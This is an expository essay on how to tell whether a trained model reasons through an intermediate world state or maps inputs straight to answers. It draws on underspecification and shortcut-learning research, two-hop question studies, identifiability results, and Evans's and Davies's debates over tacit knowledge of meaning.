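# How to tell a model that reasons through a world model from one that maps inputs straight to answers

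## Two ways to get the same answers

Machine learning builds a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs match a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the procedure for getting from input to output, and the examples usually show only inputs and right answers, so two models can agree on every example while working differently inside. One may first work out the relevant state of the world (who is related to whom, where the pieces stand on a board) and then derive the answer from it, while the other may go from question to answer without working out that state. Much of the argument over whether large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have "world models" or merely imitate their training text is about which of these descriptions fits.

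Suppose Ann's mother is Ruth, and Ruth was born in Leeds. One way to answer "Where was Ann's mother born?" is to find out who Ann's mother is and then look up Ruth's birthplace. Another is to store "Leeds" as the answer to the whole question. Both methods give the same answer, so nobody could tell from the answer alone which one was used.

### The basic terms

The question is the *input*, written x, and "Leeds" is the *answer*. A model maps inputs to answers. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) write this as a function f from a set of inputs to a set of labels. The *training set* is the collection of inputs and right answers used to adjust the model, and *training accuracy* is the share of those inputs the finished model answers correctly. Engineers normally keep back a *test set*, drawn at random from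 the same source, to check the model on similar inputs that were not in the training set.

A *world state* is an intermediate description of the situation from which answers can be read off. In Ann's case, it says only that the person in question is Ruth. The *state map*, h, turns the input into a world state, and the *answer map*, g, turns a world state and a question into an answer. So h takes "Where was Ann's mother born?" to Ruth, and g takes Ruth and "birthplace" to Leeds. The usual shorthand, g(h(x)), leaves out the question. *Improving Compositional Generalization using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (Ren, Galkin and colleagues, 2023) uses the same letters for the two halves of a neural network, a "backbone" h that produces an internal representation and a "task head" g that solves the task from it.

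Anyone can write any mapping as g(h(x)), for example by letting h copy the question unchanged and letting g be a list of complete questions with their answers, so the notation alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of mapping. A *decomposed mapping* applies h and then g, and it reuses the same world states or the same parts for many different inputs. Ann's brother Ben has the same mother, so a question about his mother leads to the same state, Ruth, which is also used to answer "When was Ann's mother born?" In tic-tac-toe, if the input is a list of moves, several orders of play leave the same marks on the board, so a single board position represents all of them.

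A *holistic mapping* goes from whole inputs to answers with no reused intermediate state. Its extreme form is the lookup table. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a programmer could easily write a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and that crediting the program with a model of the game would be unhelpful. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment about a machine, since named Blockhead, that answers any conceivable question by retrieving a prewritten reply from an enormous store.

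Besides a table, a model can use a *shortcut*, a rule that gives right answers on the training data without using the world state. For example, if nearly everyone in the training set was born in the same town as their mother, a model can score well on questions about the mother's birthplace by giving the person's own. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word a little more narrowly, for rules that also pass an ordinary test set and fail only on data that differ systematically from the training data. In the paper's toy example, a network tells pictures of stars from pictures of moons by the shape's position in the frame, which works as long as stars appear only in two corners and moons only in the other two.

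Ann's case is also a *two-step question*, one that needs two facts in turn. Researchers usually call such questions "two-hop" and the unstated middle item, here Ruth, the *bridge entity*. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) uses the example of the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", where John Lennon is the bridge to Yoko Ono. These questions are open to a shortcut that skips the bridge by directly associating the first item with the last. Pan, Liang and colleagues call this a factual shortcut in *Opening the Black Box* (2026). Yang, Kassner and colleagues say in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that it can arise when the first item and the answer appear in the same stretch of training text. A local newspaper that often mentions Ann and Leeds together would be enough.

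### Where a stored answer lets its user down

The difference matters in practice when something is new or changes. A multiplication table from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) observes, while a method for multiplying handles it like any other case. Similarly, a table of family questions may have an entry for Ann but none for Carl, even if the training data included the name of Carl's mother and, elsewhere, the town where she was born.

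Stored answers also become outdated. Suppose a parish register shows that Ruth was born in York. A decomposed mapping needs one correction, and the answers about Ann's mother and Ben's mother change with it. A store of whole answers keeps giving "Leeds" until someone corrects every entry that depended on the old fact. *MQuAKE* (2023) uses this dependence to test methods that edit facts in language models. Each of its questions takes two to four steps and comes with a changed fact and the answer that should follow from the change. If Ann's mother turns out to be someone other than Ruth, the second step starts from a different person, and *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) notes that replacing one fact may alter the whole chain after it.

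Reuse also spreads errors. If Ruth's birthplace is wrong, every answer that depends on it will be wrong too, whereas a separately stored entry for Ann might still be right. A decomposed mapping is easier to correct and extend, but that doesn't make it more accurate on questions it has already encountered.

### Decomposed in steps, decomposed in parts

Writers on this subject use "decomposed", and more often "compositional", for two different properties. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) finds that "compositionality" is used differently in linguistics, philosophy and category theory, with a distinct meaning and different questions in each. For trained models, the important distinction is between steps and parts.

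A mapping decomposed *in steps* applies one operation, then applies another to the result. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses arithmetic of this kind in its experiments. Four symbols each stand for an operation. The symbol 1 means "add 5" and 2 means "add 1", so a number x followed by the pair 1, 2 should give (x + 5) + 1, or x + 6. A network could compute x + 5 on the way, or it could learn that the pair means "add 6" and never compute x + 5. Ann's case has the same structure, with Ruth in the place of x + 5.

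A mapping decomposed *in parts* handles each attribute on its own. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with four objects and two-digit labels: blue box 00, blue circle 01, red box 10, red circle 11. The first digit gives the colour and the second gives the shape, so the coding is compositional. If the two red objects swap labels, every object still has its own label, but the second digit now has opposite meanings for blue and red objects. The thesis calls a coding like this holistic. Of the 24 ways to give four objects four different labels, 8 are compositional (either digit can give the colour, and 0 and 1 can be assigned either way within each digit) and 16 are holistic. With three colours and three shapes, only 72 of the 362,880 one-to-one codings keep colour and shape separate, which supports the remark by Ren and colleagues that a coding picked at random is unlikely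 to be compositional.

The two properties often occur together, as in a model that first extracts the attributes of a scene and then combines them, but neither implies the other. A network might have steps without parts if it goes from Ann to Ruth to Leeds but represents Ruth as an arbitrary pattern, with no separate place for her age, sex or family. A network that assigns the two-digit labels can have parts without steps, because it can work out colour and shape at the same time. An experiment that establishes one property therefore leaves the other open, and it helps to check which of the two an author means by "compositional".

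### Which function, and which route

The question "What has the model learned?" can be about the *function*, meaning which answer the model gives for each input, including inputs nobody has tried. It can also be about the *route*, the procedure the model uses to get from input to answer.

Suppose two models both answer correctly about Ann. The first composes its answer, going through the mother, while the second uses a lookup table that has no entry for Carl. They have learned different functions, and asking about Carl reveals the difference. If the table is extended to cover Carl and everyone else, the two functions become identical and no question can separate the models, even though only the first goes through the mother. *Representation in large language models* makes the general point that any function over a finite set of inputs that a system computes using representations could also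 be computed with a lookup table.

Cognitive scientists faced this problem decades ago, when they asked whether a computer program that matches human performance also explains it. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard vocabulary to Zenon Pylyshyn, who called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent only if they also use the same algorithm and the same basic operations. In the vision scientist David Marr's scheme, weak equivalence is a match at the computational level, which describes what a system computes, and strong equivalence is a match at the algorithmic level, which describes how.

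Behavioural tests can, at least in principle, show which function a model computes, by using inputs on which the candidate functions give different answers. They give only indirect evidence of how the model computes it, though that evidence can be good. A full lookup table takes a lot of storage. With 1,000 entities and 20 facts about each, all leading to other entities in the set, there are 20,000 single facts and 400,000 two-step questions. According to *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), a network that memorises has to store the single facts and the answers to the two-step questions in its training set, while one that composes facts needs at most two copies of the single facts. A network is also very unlikely to have stored an answer that training never supplied, so correct answers to a wide range of new questions make a plain lookup table unlikely.

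Learned representations alone do not establish a world state. Some critics describe language models as approximate lookup tables, which match a new input to the stored one it most resembles. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of a toy English–French translator that has no entry for "kitty" but sorts words by pairs of letters. "Kitty" shares most of its pairs with "kitten", so the translator correctly outputs *chaton*. The paper argues that the letter-pair groupings are themselves learned representations. That seems fair, but they represent spelling and nothing about cats. Asked where Anna's mother was born, the same kind of system would give the birthplace of Ann's mother.

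A real network may use both methods. It may store the answer for a much-discussed family and compose the answer for an obscure one, or use a world state in one subject but not in another. Li and colleagues call a world model that operates only on some inputs "local", and they suspect that this is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system. They also think it possible that many networks combine a world model with assorted rules of thumb. A network can even use several routes at once on a single input. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude does mental addition by estimating the sum roughly while calculating the last digit exactly. When asked how it got the result, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so a model's own account of its route is weak evidence. Whether a model reasons through a world state may therefore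 depend on the group of inputs, and a figure averaged over all of them can hide the difference.

### The main tools

A *held-out combination* is a test input whose parts all appeared in training, but never together. Ren and colleagues give the example of showing a red circle to a model that has seen red squares and blue circles. Another example is a question about Carl's mother, put to a model that was trained on the two facts separately. Such inputs mainly test the function a model computes, because a model that combines the parts has what it needs to answer them, while a table of training examples does not.

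*Grokking* is when a model begins to succeed on unseen cases long after it has fitted its training data. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on two-step questions. Training accuracy was nearly perfect well before accuracy on new combinations began to climb, so a test's result can depend on how long the model has been trained.

Researchers can test which route a network takes to its answers by examining its internal activity. A *probe* is a small model trained to read some quantity from that activity. If a simple probe can recover "Ruth" while the network is processing the question about Ann's mother, the information is present, but the network may not be using it. Li and colleagues describe a network with a good world model in one part of its internal state and an output that depends only on another part.

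An *intervention* deals with that possibility by changing the internal activity and observing the output. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic replaced its internal features for Texas with those for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The equivalent for Ann would be to replace the pattern for Ruth with the pattern for another woman, born in Cork. If the answer becomes "Cork", the network was using the mother to find the town. If it stays "Leeds", the answer may have come from a stored entry, or from a second route that the experimenter did not change.

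## Why a perfect fit to the training data leaves the question open

A perfect training score does not show which function a model has learned, and even a complete record of its answers does not show how it computes them. In a small invented language, we can count both the functions that fit the training data and the procedures that would produce the same answers.

The philosopher Gareth Evans introduced a simple language in a 1981 paper on what speakers know when they understand a sentence. It has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on), and each sentence combines one name with one predicate, which makes 100 sentences. If a names John and F means "is bald", then Fa is true if and only if John is bald. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) compares two theories, T1 and T2, that agree about what every sentence means. T1 has 100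 axioms, or basic statements, one for each sentence. T2 has 21 axioms. Ten give the objects the names refer to, ten give the conditions for satisfying the predicates, and the last is the rule that a sentence is true if and only if the object named satisfies the predicate.

Here the input is a sentence and the answer is its meaning. A learner that works as T1 describes has a holistic mapping, which is a lookup table with 100 entries. A learner that works as T2 describes has a mapping decomposed into parts, because it uses the same entry for John in ten different sentences.

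### What eighty sentences leave open

Suppose a learner trains on 80 of the 100 sentences and gets every one right. If each of the other 20 could have any of the 100 meanings, there are 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, ways to complete the language, and all of them fit the training data perfectly. Even if the learner knows that no two sentences share a meaning, 20! completions remain, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

A learner that composes treats each meaning as a pair, an individual and a property, and assumes that a word makes the same contribution wherever it occurs. Learning that Fa means that John is bald therefore fixes the meanings of both F and a. Ten sentences that each introduce a new name and a new predicate (Fa, Gb, Hc and so on) fix all 20 words, and with them the other 90 sentences. The choice of sentences matters, since ten sentences about John would fix every predicate but only one name. Even 80 sentences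 leave two names undetermined if they combine only eight of the names with all ten predicates. Each of those two names could refer to any of ten individuals, so 100 completions remain, which is still far fewer than 10⁴⁰.

The two learners differ in that one assumes each word makes the same contribution to the meaning of every sentence. There are 10²⁰⁰ ways to assign the 100 meanings to the 100 sentences, and only 10²⁰ of them satisfy this assumption. After training on 80 sentences that together include every word, 10⁴⁰ of all the possible assignments still fit, but only one of those that satisfy the assumption does. The assumption also has to cover the form of the answers. If the meanings were arbitrary code numbers, with nothing to show that 17 and 18 both concern John, knowing that the number depends on the name and the predicate wouldn't help, because that is true of any table.

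The 80 sentences fit a word-by-word scheme without a single exception, which is strong evidence that the language is compositional. If someone had assigned their meanings at random, the chance that they would all fit some such scheme would be at most 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. But the fit is not evidence of how the learner produces its answers, because a learner that had memorised the 80 sentences would reproduce the same pattern.

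### When the test set has the same gaps

Engineers also check a model on a test set. In Evans's language, a learner that gets the remaining 20 sentences right has learned the right function. Real test sets are less helpful because they come from the same source as the training data and have the same gaps. Suppose people only use the first five names with the first five predicates, and the last five names with the last five predicates. The training and test sentences would then all come from the same 50, and a perfect score on those would leave 10¹⁰⁰ ways to interpret the other 50.

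D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Their simplest example is a simulated epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time D that a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early case counts determine only this difference. With time in days, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3, so the early curves coincide. But about 3% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, compared with about 40% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the initial value of D they used for the fitting.

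They found the same thing in full-sized networks. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. On ordinary test images, the average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The two scores were at most weakly related, so the ordinary test score was of little use for picking out the more robust copies. The copies had learned different functions even on ordinary images, where any two disagreed about 16% of the time on average.

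When the training data leave the question open, faults vary from one copy of a model to another. With more familiar shortcuts, every well-trained model should have the same fault. For example, doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, and a model that uses the ink to predict cancer scores better on images from that source. D'Amour and colleagues found faults that did vary when they made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, that again differed only in their seeds. On a test of sentence similarity, the versions all scored between 0.87 and 0.90. But when the sentences mentioned occupations, the correlation between a version's judgements and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions relied on gender much more than others, and their ordinary test scores did little to show which.

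Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, searched for such alternatives by training several models on the same data, with a penalty whenever two models were sensitive to the same changes in the input. On questions about photographs, three of the models gave identical answers to most of the training and validation examples while relying on different parts of the picture. Because the penalty forces the models to differ, the experiment shows that the alternatives exist but not how often ordinary training would find them. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, we cannot use accuracy on familiar data to identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar data. The composing learner's advantage over the table came from such an assumption.

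### The same answers from different states

Now let the learner get all 100 sentences right, so that there is no doubt about its function. Its route is still open. Suppose it uses a state map h and an answer map g. Take any invertible relabelling p of the states, meaning a rule that exchanges states for one another without merging any, so that a reverse rule p⁻¹ undoes it. Then, writing ∘ for "after",

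g∘h = (g∘p⁻¹)∘(p∘h).

For example, suppose p swaps the state for "John, bald" with the state for "Harry, happy". The new state map, p∘h, takes Fa to the state that used to stand for "Harry, happy". The new answer map, g∘p⁻¹, treats that state as "John, bald". Every answer stays the same because the new answer map undoes the relabelling. With 100 states there are 100! relabellings, about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷. Only about 2.6 × 10¹³ of them keep one place for the individual and another for the property. Nearly all the others scramble the two but still give the right answers.

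How much this matters depends on what one wants to know. If a state arises whenever a sentence concerns John's baldness, and leads to answers about John's baldness, it seems reasonable to say that it stands for John's baldness, whatever pattern of activity it is. To that extent, relabelling changes only the notation. But relabelling can also change whether the state has a part for John that appears in the states for other sentences about him. In Evans's language all 100 meanings are different, so any state map that supports the right answers has to give each sentence its own state. All such state maps are therefore relabellings of one another, including the one that just copies the sentence. This means the table and the word-by-word scheme can differ only in how their states are put together.

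The training data leave a model's internal states less constrained when inputs share answers. Suppose Ann's mother, Ruth, and Carl's mother, Joan, were both born in Leeds. A model that only answers questions about birthplaces could use a separate state for each woman or one state for both. Relabelling the states can't turn one of these models into the other, because the second doesn't distinguish between the women. Asking when each woman was born would reveal the difference. More generally, theorems give conditions under which the data do determine the states.

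Making the language infinite gets rid of the lookup table, since, as Wright remarks, we do not understand what it would be to build a computer with infinitely many independent items of information in its program. But it still leaves a choice between finite sets of rules that fit equally well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* recounts an example of W. V. Quine's in which two Danish schools teach English from different grammars, one old-fashioned and one streamlined, that allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences. The boys all end up sounding alike, so both grammars fit all of them, even though each grammar guides only the half who were taught it.

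### Representation and process

Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1970s, in a dispute over mental images. Some held that people store visual information in a picture-like form, and others that they store it as abstract descriptions, or propositions. *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978) argued that behaviour alone could never settle the dispute, because an experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that work on it, and a change in the processes can compensate for a change in the representation.

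His proof extends the relabelling argument to a system that works through several steps. An encoding process E turns a stimulus S into an internal state, a process T transforms the state, and a decoding process D turns the result into a response, D(T(E(S))). Now take a rival theory with states of some other kind, and let f be a one-to-one mapping from the original states to the rival's, with an inverse that a machine could compute. Give the rival these processes:

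E\* = f∘E, T\* = f∘T∘f⁻¹, D\* = D∘f⁻¹.

When the rival applies its operations in order, each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it, so the response is again D(T(E(S))). The rival can also reproduce reaction times because it goes through a matching series of steps, though Anderson has to assume that it performs the conversions quickly enough not to fall behind the original.

In his worked example, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the letter is a grid of ones and zeros, which turns by a small angle at each step until it is upright. In the propositional theory, the letter is a list of strokes with their lengths and angles, and the number for its orientation changes a little at each step. In both theories, the result is then compared with a stored letter, and both predict that a more tilted letter takes longer. The formula for T\* guarantees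 that some rival process exists, but a simpler one may do the same job. Here, the propositional version never has to convert its list into a grid and back.

Zenon Pylyshyn had already written that representation and process should be analysed as a pair. Anderson quotes him on this but draws a different conclusion about imagery. Pylyshyn's standard of strong equivalence, which requires the algorithm to match too, suggests one reply. By that standard, a rival that converts its states into the original theory's format, applies the original process and converts them back is a different theory, even if its answers and timings match. Anderson partly agrees, accepting that parsimony would be a reason to reject the rival if this roundabout process were the simplest one available to it.

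Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. One fallacy he lists is the assumption that an invertible function relates the states of competing theories. This seems the right assumption to challenge, because if one theory merges states that the other keeps apart, as with Ruth and Joan, no such function exists and the proof does not apply. The theorem itself still holds, since Anderson explicitly states this condition, which he calls "preservation of internal distinctions". The remaining dispute is over how many real theories meet it. Anderson thought that the two sides in the imagery debate did, while Hayes-Roth held that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

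Anderson's claim is also limited. Many theories make different predictions, and an experiment that refutes one theory refutes all its equivalents. He also allowed that researchers might infer from parsimony and efficiency that people use more than one kind of representation, but not which kinds. He thought identifying the kinds would require decisive physiological data, and that such data were unlikely to become available. Researchers can read every internal value of an artificial network, so they have the equivalent data from the start, but more than one explanation may fit those values too.

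### When a decomposition counts

If a model's answers don't determine how it computed them, then "decomposed" has to describe the computation. Writing the model as g(h(x)) is not enough, because h can copy the sentence and g can look up the answer, or h can compute the answer and g can return it unchanged. T1 decomposes in both ways. A meaningful decomposition needs some further condition, and the obvious candidates are reuse, compression and causal role.

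Requiring reuse rules out an h that copies the sentence, because each of the 100 sentences then has its own state. But it can fail to rule out an h that computes the answer. If h maps the questions about Ann's mother and Carl's mother to "Leeds", one state serves two inputs, yet the model has worked out nothing about the world except the answer. So the condition should require reuse across different questions as well as different inputs. A model could use "Ruth", but not "Leeds", to help answer when Ann's mother was born.

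Compression is not a reliable test of whether a model composes. T2 does have fewer axioms than T1, 21 to 100, and in general n names and n predicates need 2n + 1 axioms if the theory composes and n² if it lists every combination. But with two names and two predicates, the composing theory needs five axioms and the list needs four, so a model could compose without saving anything. A saving doesn't show that a model composes, either. An ordinary file-compression program would shorten T1 by exploiting repeated strings of letters, but anyone who wanted the meaning of a sentence would still have to unpack the list and look it up. Shortcuts can take even less space, as the rule "Give the person's own birthplace" is far shorter than a family tree.

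Causal role requires that changing the state changes the answer. This rules out a model that works out "Ruth" in one place but takes its answer from a table in another. It doesn't rule out a state that is just a copy of the question, because changing the copy from Ann to Carl makes the table return Carl's answer, just as a real question about Carl would.

Reuse and causal role together make a better test. A state, or part of one, should contribute to many answers, and changing it should change those answers and no others. Changing the entry for John alters ten sentences in a learner that works as T2 describes, whereas no entry affects more than one sentence in a learner that works as T1 describes. Compression is a useful hint of reuse, since reused parts usually save space.

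### How understanding is gained, lost and revised

Evans had proposed a similar condition. He suggested that to know what the name *a* stands for is to be disposed, on hearing *a* with any predicate one understands, to judge the sentence true if and only if John has the property in question. He called such knowledge *tacit*, since speakers need not be able to state it. But someone who has memorised T1 will make the same ten judgements about John. *Interpreting Images*, which asks whether people understand pictures in the way they understand sentences, explains that Evans avoided this problem by requiring "full-blooded" dispositions, where a single underlying state helps to cause all ten judgements. On this reading, a speaker who tacitly knows T1 has 100 separate states, while one who tacitly knows T2 has only 20, each involved in judging ten sentences, with two states involved in each sentence.

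The two theories make different predictions about learning and forgetting. If T2 is right, a speaker who has learned Fa and Gb should understand Fb and Ga without having encountered them. A speaker who stops understanding Fa, through illness or forgetfulness, should tend to lose all ten sentences that contain a, all ten that contain F, or, if both words are lost, all 19 that contain either. T1 gives no reason to expect any of this. Evans thought that a satisfactory account of the brain would decide between the theories. Wright thinks Evans has the order backwards, because we would use evidence about learning and loss to choose between accounts of the brain.

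Wright agrees that such evidence would be highly significant, but he doubts that it supports T2 in particular. We could keep T1 and add that a single brain state plays a part in understanding every sentence that contains a. That would cover the same facts about learning and loss without attributing to the speaker any axiom about John. Wright also notes that Evans speaks of 20 states although T2 has 21 axioms. The dispositions for names and predicates already produce the right judgements about whole sentences, so the rule of combination is redundant. Finally, Evans explains understanding a name in terms of understanding predicates, and vice versa. Wright grants that this is how we ordinarily think of understanding a word, but he expects a disposition to have an independent description.

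The amended T1 includes a single part that has a causal role in ten sentences, which is what matters for whether a mapping is decomposed. It leaves open whether that part concerns John or just the letter a. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) reports Miller's reply that a theory is a theory of meaning if it has to deliver the right meanings for whole sentences, whatever its axioms look like. That may be enough for a theory of language, but Wright's doubt is worth keeping in mind with a trained model. A network might reuse one part for every question that contains the word "Ann" and still hold nothing about the person. If it also used that part when a question called her "Ben's sister", that would be better evidence that the part concerns Ann herself.

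In 1987, Martin Davies revised Evans's idea to remove its circularity. Suppose the axioms in a theory that yield the meanings of some sentences also yield the meaning of another. His definition, as *Interpreting Images* gives it, then requires the states that cause a speaker's judgements about the first sentences to be enough to cause the right judgement about the other. In T2, for example, the axioms behind "Harry is sad" and "John is happy" also yield "Harry is happy", so the states behind the first two judgements must be enough to cause the third.

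Davies then found a counterexample to his own definition. In it, a speaker's brain stores the 100 sentence meanings of T1 in 100 separate compartments. By coincidence, the compartments form a grid, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate, and nutrients reach them along the rows and columns. If a row closes, the speaker loses every sentence containing that row's name. The pattern of loss is the same as if the speaker had 20 word entries, even though there are none. To exclude this case, Davies added a condition about revision: when the speaker changes a judgement about one sentence, the same states should bring about corresponding changes in the others. The grid fails this condition because rewriting one compartment leaves the other 99 unchanged.

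Revision can distinguish even two theories that both build sentence meanings from word meanings. Davies's *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* compares T2, which has 21 axioms, with T3, which has 20. That one axiom is the 5% difference in the paper's title. T3 has no separate rule of combination, because each predicate's axiom gives the condition under which a sentence made from that predicate and any name is true. T2 and T3 use the same words, so they predict much the same pattern when a speaker learns or forgets a word. But suppose speakers begin to use Fa to mean that John is *not* bald. If the change comes from T2's rule of combination, all 100 sentences become denials. Under T3, a change to the axiom for F reverses ten sentences and leaves the other 90 unchanged. Evans's 20 states seem to fit T3 rather better than the theory he meant them for.

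| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms | 100 sentences | 20 words and a rule of combination | 20 words, with the rule inside each predicate |
| After learning Fa and Gb | Fb is still unknown | Fb follows | Fb follows |
| After losing the name a | no such entry to lose | ten sentences go | ten sentences go |
| Most sentences that one revised axiom can change | 1 | 100 | 10 |

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* gives a reason to doubt that revision settles the question. If an accident of how a system is built can imitate the pattern of loss, another accident might imitate the pattern of revision. For example, a table could have a script attached that copies every correction along the row. But to turn "John is bald" into "Harry is bald" and then make the right change to each of the other nine sentences, the script would have to use the way their meanings depend on the name. The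 table and script together would then contain a good deal of T2, and it would no longer be clear that they are a counterexample.

Wright's own proposal is looser. He compares speakers to homing pigeons. We could write a program that finds the way home using only what a pigeon can sense, then ask whether the pigeon embodies that program. The states that embody it need not match its axioms one to one. Wright admits that "embody" badly needs explaining, but his proposal suits neural networks, because a network may spread the entry for John over thousands of numbers that also help to encode Harry.

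Davies did not think that neural networks could meet his conditions for tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that large language models can, and that there is convincing though preliminary evidence that some do. She starts from the point that conforming to a rule means little. A network that sorts cats from dogs may fit both the rule "pointed ears, therefore cat" and the rule "slit pupils, therefore cat". A picture of a dog with pointed ears would help to decide between them. To find out whether a network has anything like an entry for John, one can adapt the tests that Evans and Davies proposed for speakers. One can withhold some of the sentences about him during training, disable part of the network and see which sentences fail together, or change what the network has stored about one sentence and check the other nine.

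## When the training data do determine the intermediate states

In Evans's language, 80 sentences determined the other 20 once the learner assumed that each word makes the same contribution everywhere. Researchers have proved several results of this kind for trained models. Each shows that every solution consistent with certain training data and assumptions must agree on a particular thing, such as an intermediate state or a rule for combining facts. That thing is then *identifiable*. These results depend heavily on their assumptions, which in some cases include much of what one wants to find out.

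### When two facts fix a third

*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) studies models that represent every person or thing as a point in space and every relation as an arrow with a fixed length and direction. Such a model learns that Ann's mother is Ruth by adjusting Ann's point, Ruth's point and the "mother" arrow until the arrow leads from Ann to Ruth. It uses the same "mother" arrow for everyone.

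Let r_x be the arrow for "mother", r_y the arrow for "birthplace" and r_z the arrow for "mother's birthplace". We know that r_z = r_x + r_y, but the model starts with three unrelated arrows and has to get this law from the facts. Suppose it trains on three of them:

Ann + r_x − Ruth = 0

Ruth + r_y − Leeds = 0

Ann + r_z − Leeds = 0

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third cancels Ann, Ruth and Leeds, which leaves r_x + r_y − r_z = 0. Every arrangement of points and arrows that fits these facts therefore satisfies the law, so the law also holds for Carl and his mother.

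The law no longer has to hold if the third fact is instead about a stranger, Dora, whose mother was born in Cork: Dora + r_z − Cork = 0. Suppose everything lies on a line and the data fix Ann at 0, Ruth at 2, Leeds at 5 and Dora at 10. Then r_x is 2 and r_y is 3. If Cork is at 15, r_z is 5 and the law holds. But Cork could also be at 17, which makes r_z 7. All three facts still fit perfectly, but the arrow for "mother's birthplace" now takes Ann two units past Leeds. More training on the same facts would not move Cork, because they already fit.

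The general criterion represents each fact as a row of coefficients, with +1 for the starting point, +1 for the relation, −1 for the end point and 0 for everything else. A fixed position also gets a row, with a single +1. The law has its own row, the contrast vector, with +1 for r_x, +1 for r_y and −1 for r_z. Rydel proves that, if at least one solution obeys the law, the law is identifiable exactly when the contrast vector is a weighted sum of the training rows. In that case, every solution that fits the training facts obeys the law. Otherwise, part of the contrast vector points in a direction that the facts do not constrain, and moving the solution in that direction breaks the law while still fitting all the training facts.

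Rydel measures the ambiguity as the share of the contrast vector's length that lies in unconstrained directions, so it is zero when the law is identifiable. In Dora's case, the only unconstrained direction shifts Cork and r_z by the same amount, and the ambiguity is 1/√6, or about 0.41. Rydel's own experiment used four such pairs instead of Dora and Cork, all sharing one r_z, which gives 1/√15, or 0.258.

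In that experiment, the networks first learned 16 two-step chains like Ann–Ruth–Leeds, along with the four unconnected facts about r_z. Rydel then made two copies of each network and kept training both, adding to one copy's data a single fact that joined the two ends of one chain. The networks stored their points and arrows either in one matrix or as a product of two or three matrices, which changes how they learn but not what they can represent. The table shows accuracy on withheld facts after another 2,000 passes through the data, averaged over 200 artificial worlds.

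| Matrices | With the linking fact | Without it | Median passes to reach 90% with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.4% | 10.9% | 1,850 |
| 2 | 100% | 3.2% | 160 |
| 3 | 100% | 2.6% | 60 |

The 77.4% reflects slow learning, since every network that received the linking fact eventually reached 90%. In a further experiment, the networks learned two 3 × 3 grids that used the same arrows, but nothing in the data determined where the second grid lay relative to the first. Adding a single fact that joined the grids determined this, and therefore the answers to all 80 withheld comparisons between them. Before the networks received this fact, they got at most one of these comparisons right on average. After 30,000 more passes, they got between 77.8 and 80 right. In most of the linked worlds, adding the fact also made the network lose at least one fact it had already learned, but it recovered them all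 in 467 of the 468 cases.

A network can score low on withheld facts for two reasons. The training data may not determine the answer, or they may determine it but the network may need longer to learn it. When Rydel trained networks on 16 identifiable laws at once, they learned all of them, but with a single matrix the slowest law typically took more than five times as long as the fastest. The criterion can be used to distinguish the two cases before training starts. It also shows whether the answers to a held-out test follow from the training data or could only be guessed.

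The criterion applies to models that already use one arrow for every fact about mothers, so it assumes reuse. A model that stores each fact separately could learn the linking fact and still get all the withheld ones wrong. The law also doesn't make Ruth a step in the calculation. When the trained network answers a question about "mother's birthplace", it goes from Ann to Leeds in one move along r_z, even though it has learned how the two relations fit together. Displacements are also a crude way to represent family relations, because the same arrow cannot lead from both Ann and her brother Ben to Ruth unless Ann and Ben occupy the same point.

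### Right answers from the wrong states

A model can work out a state of the world, apply the right rules to it and get every answer right even though the state is wrong. This is called a *reasoning shortcut*.

Most research on reasoning shortcuts concerns *neuro-symbolic* models, in which a neural network reads a few concepts from an input, such as the objects in a photograph, and fixed logical rules derive the answer from them. The network is the state map and the rules are the answer map. The training data normally include the right answers but not the concepts, because labelling concepts by hand is expensive. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) showed how to count the wrong states that such training allows.

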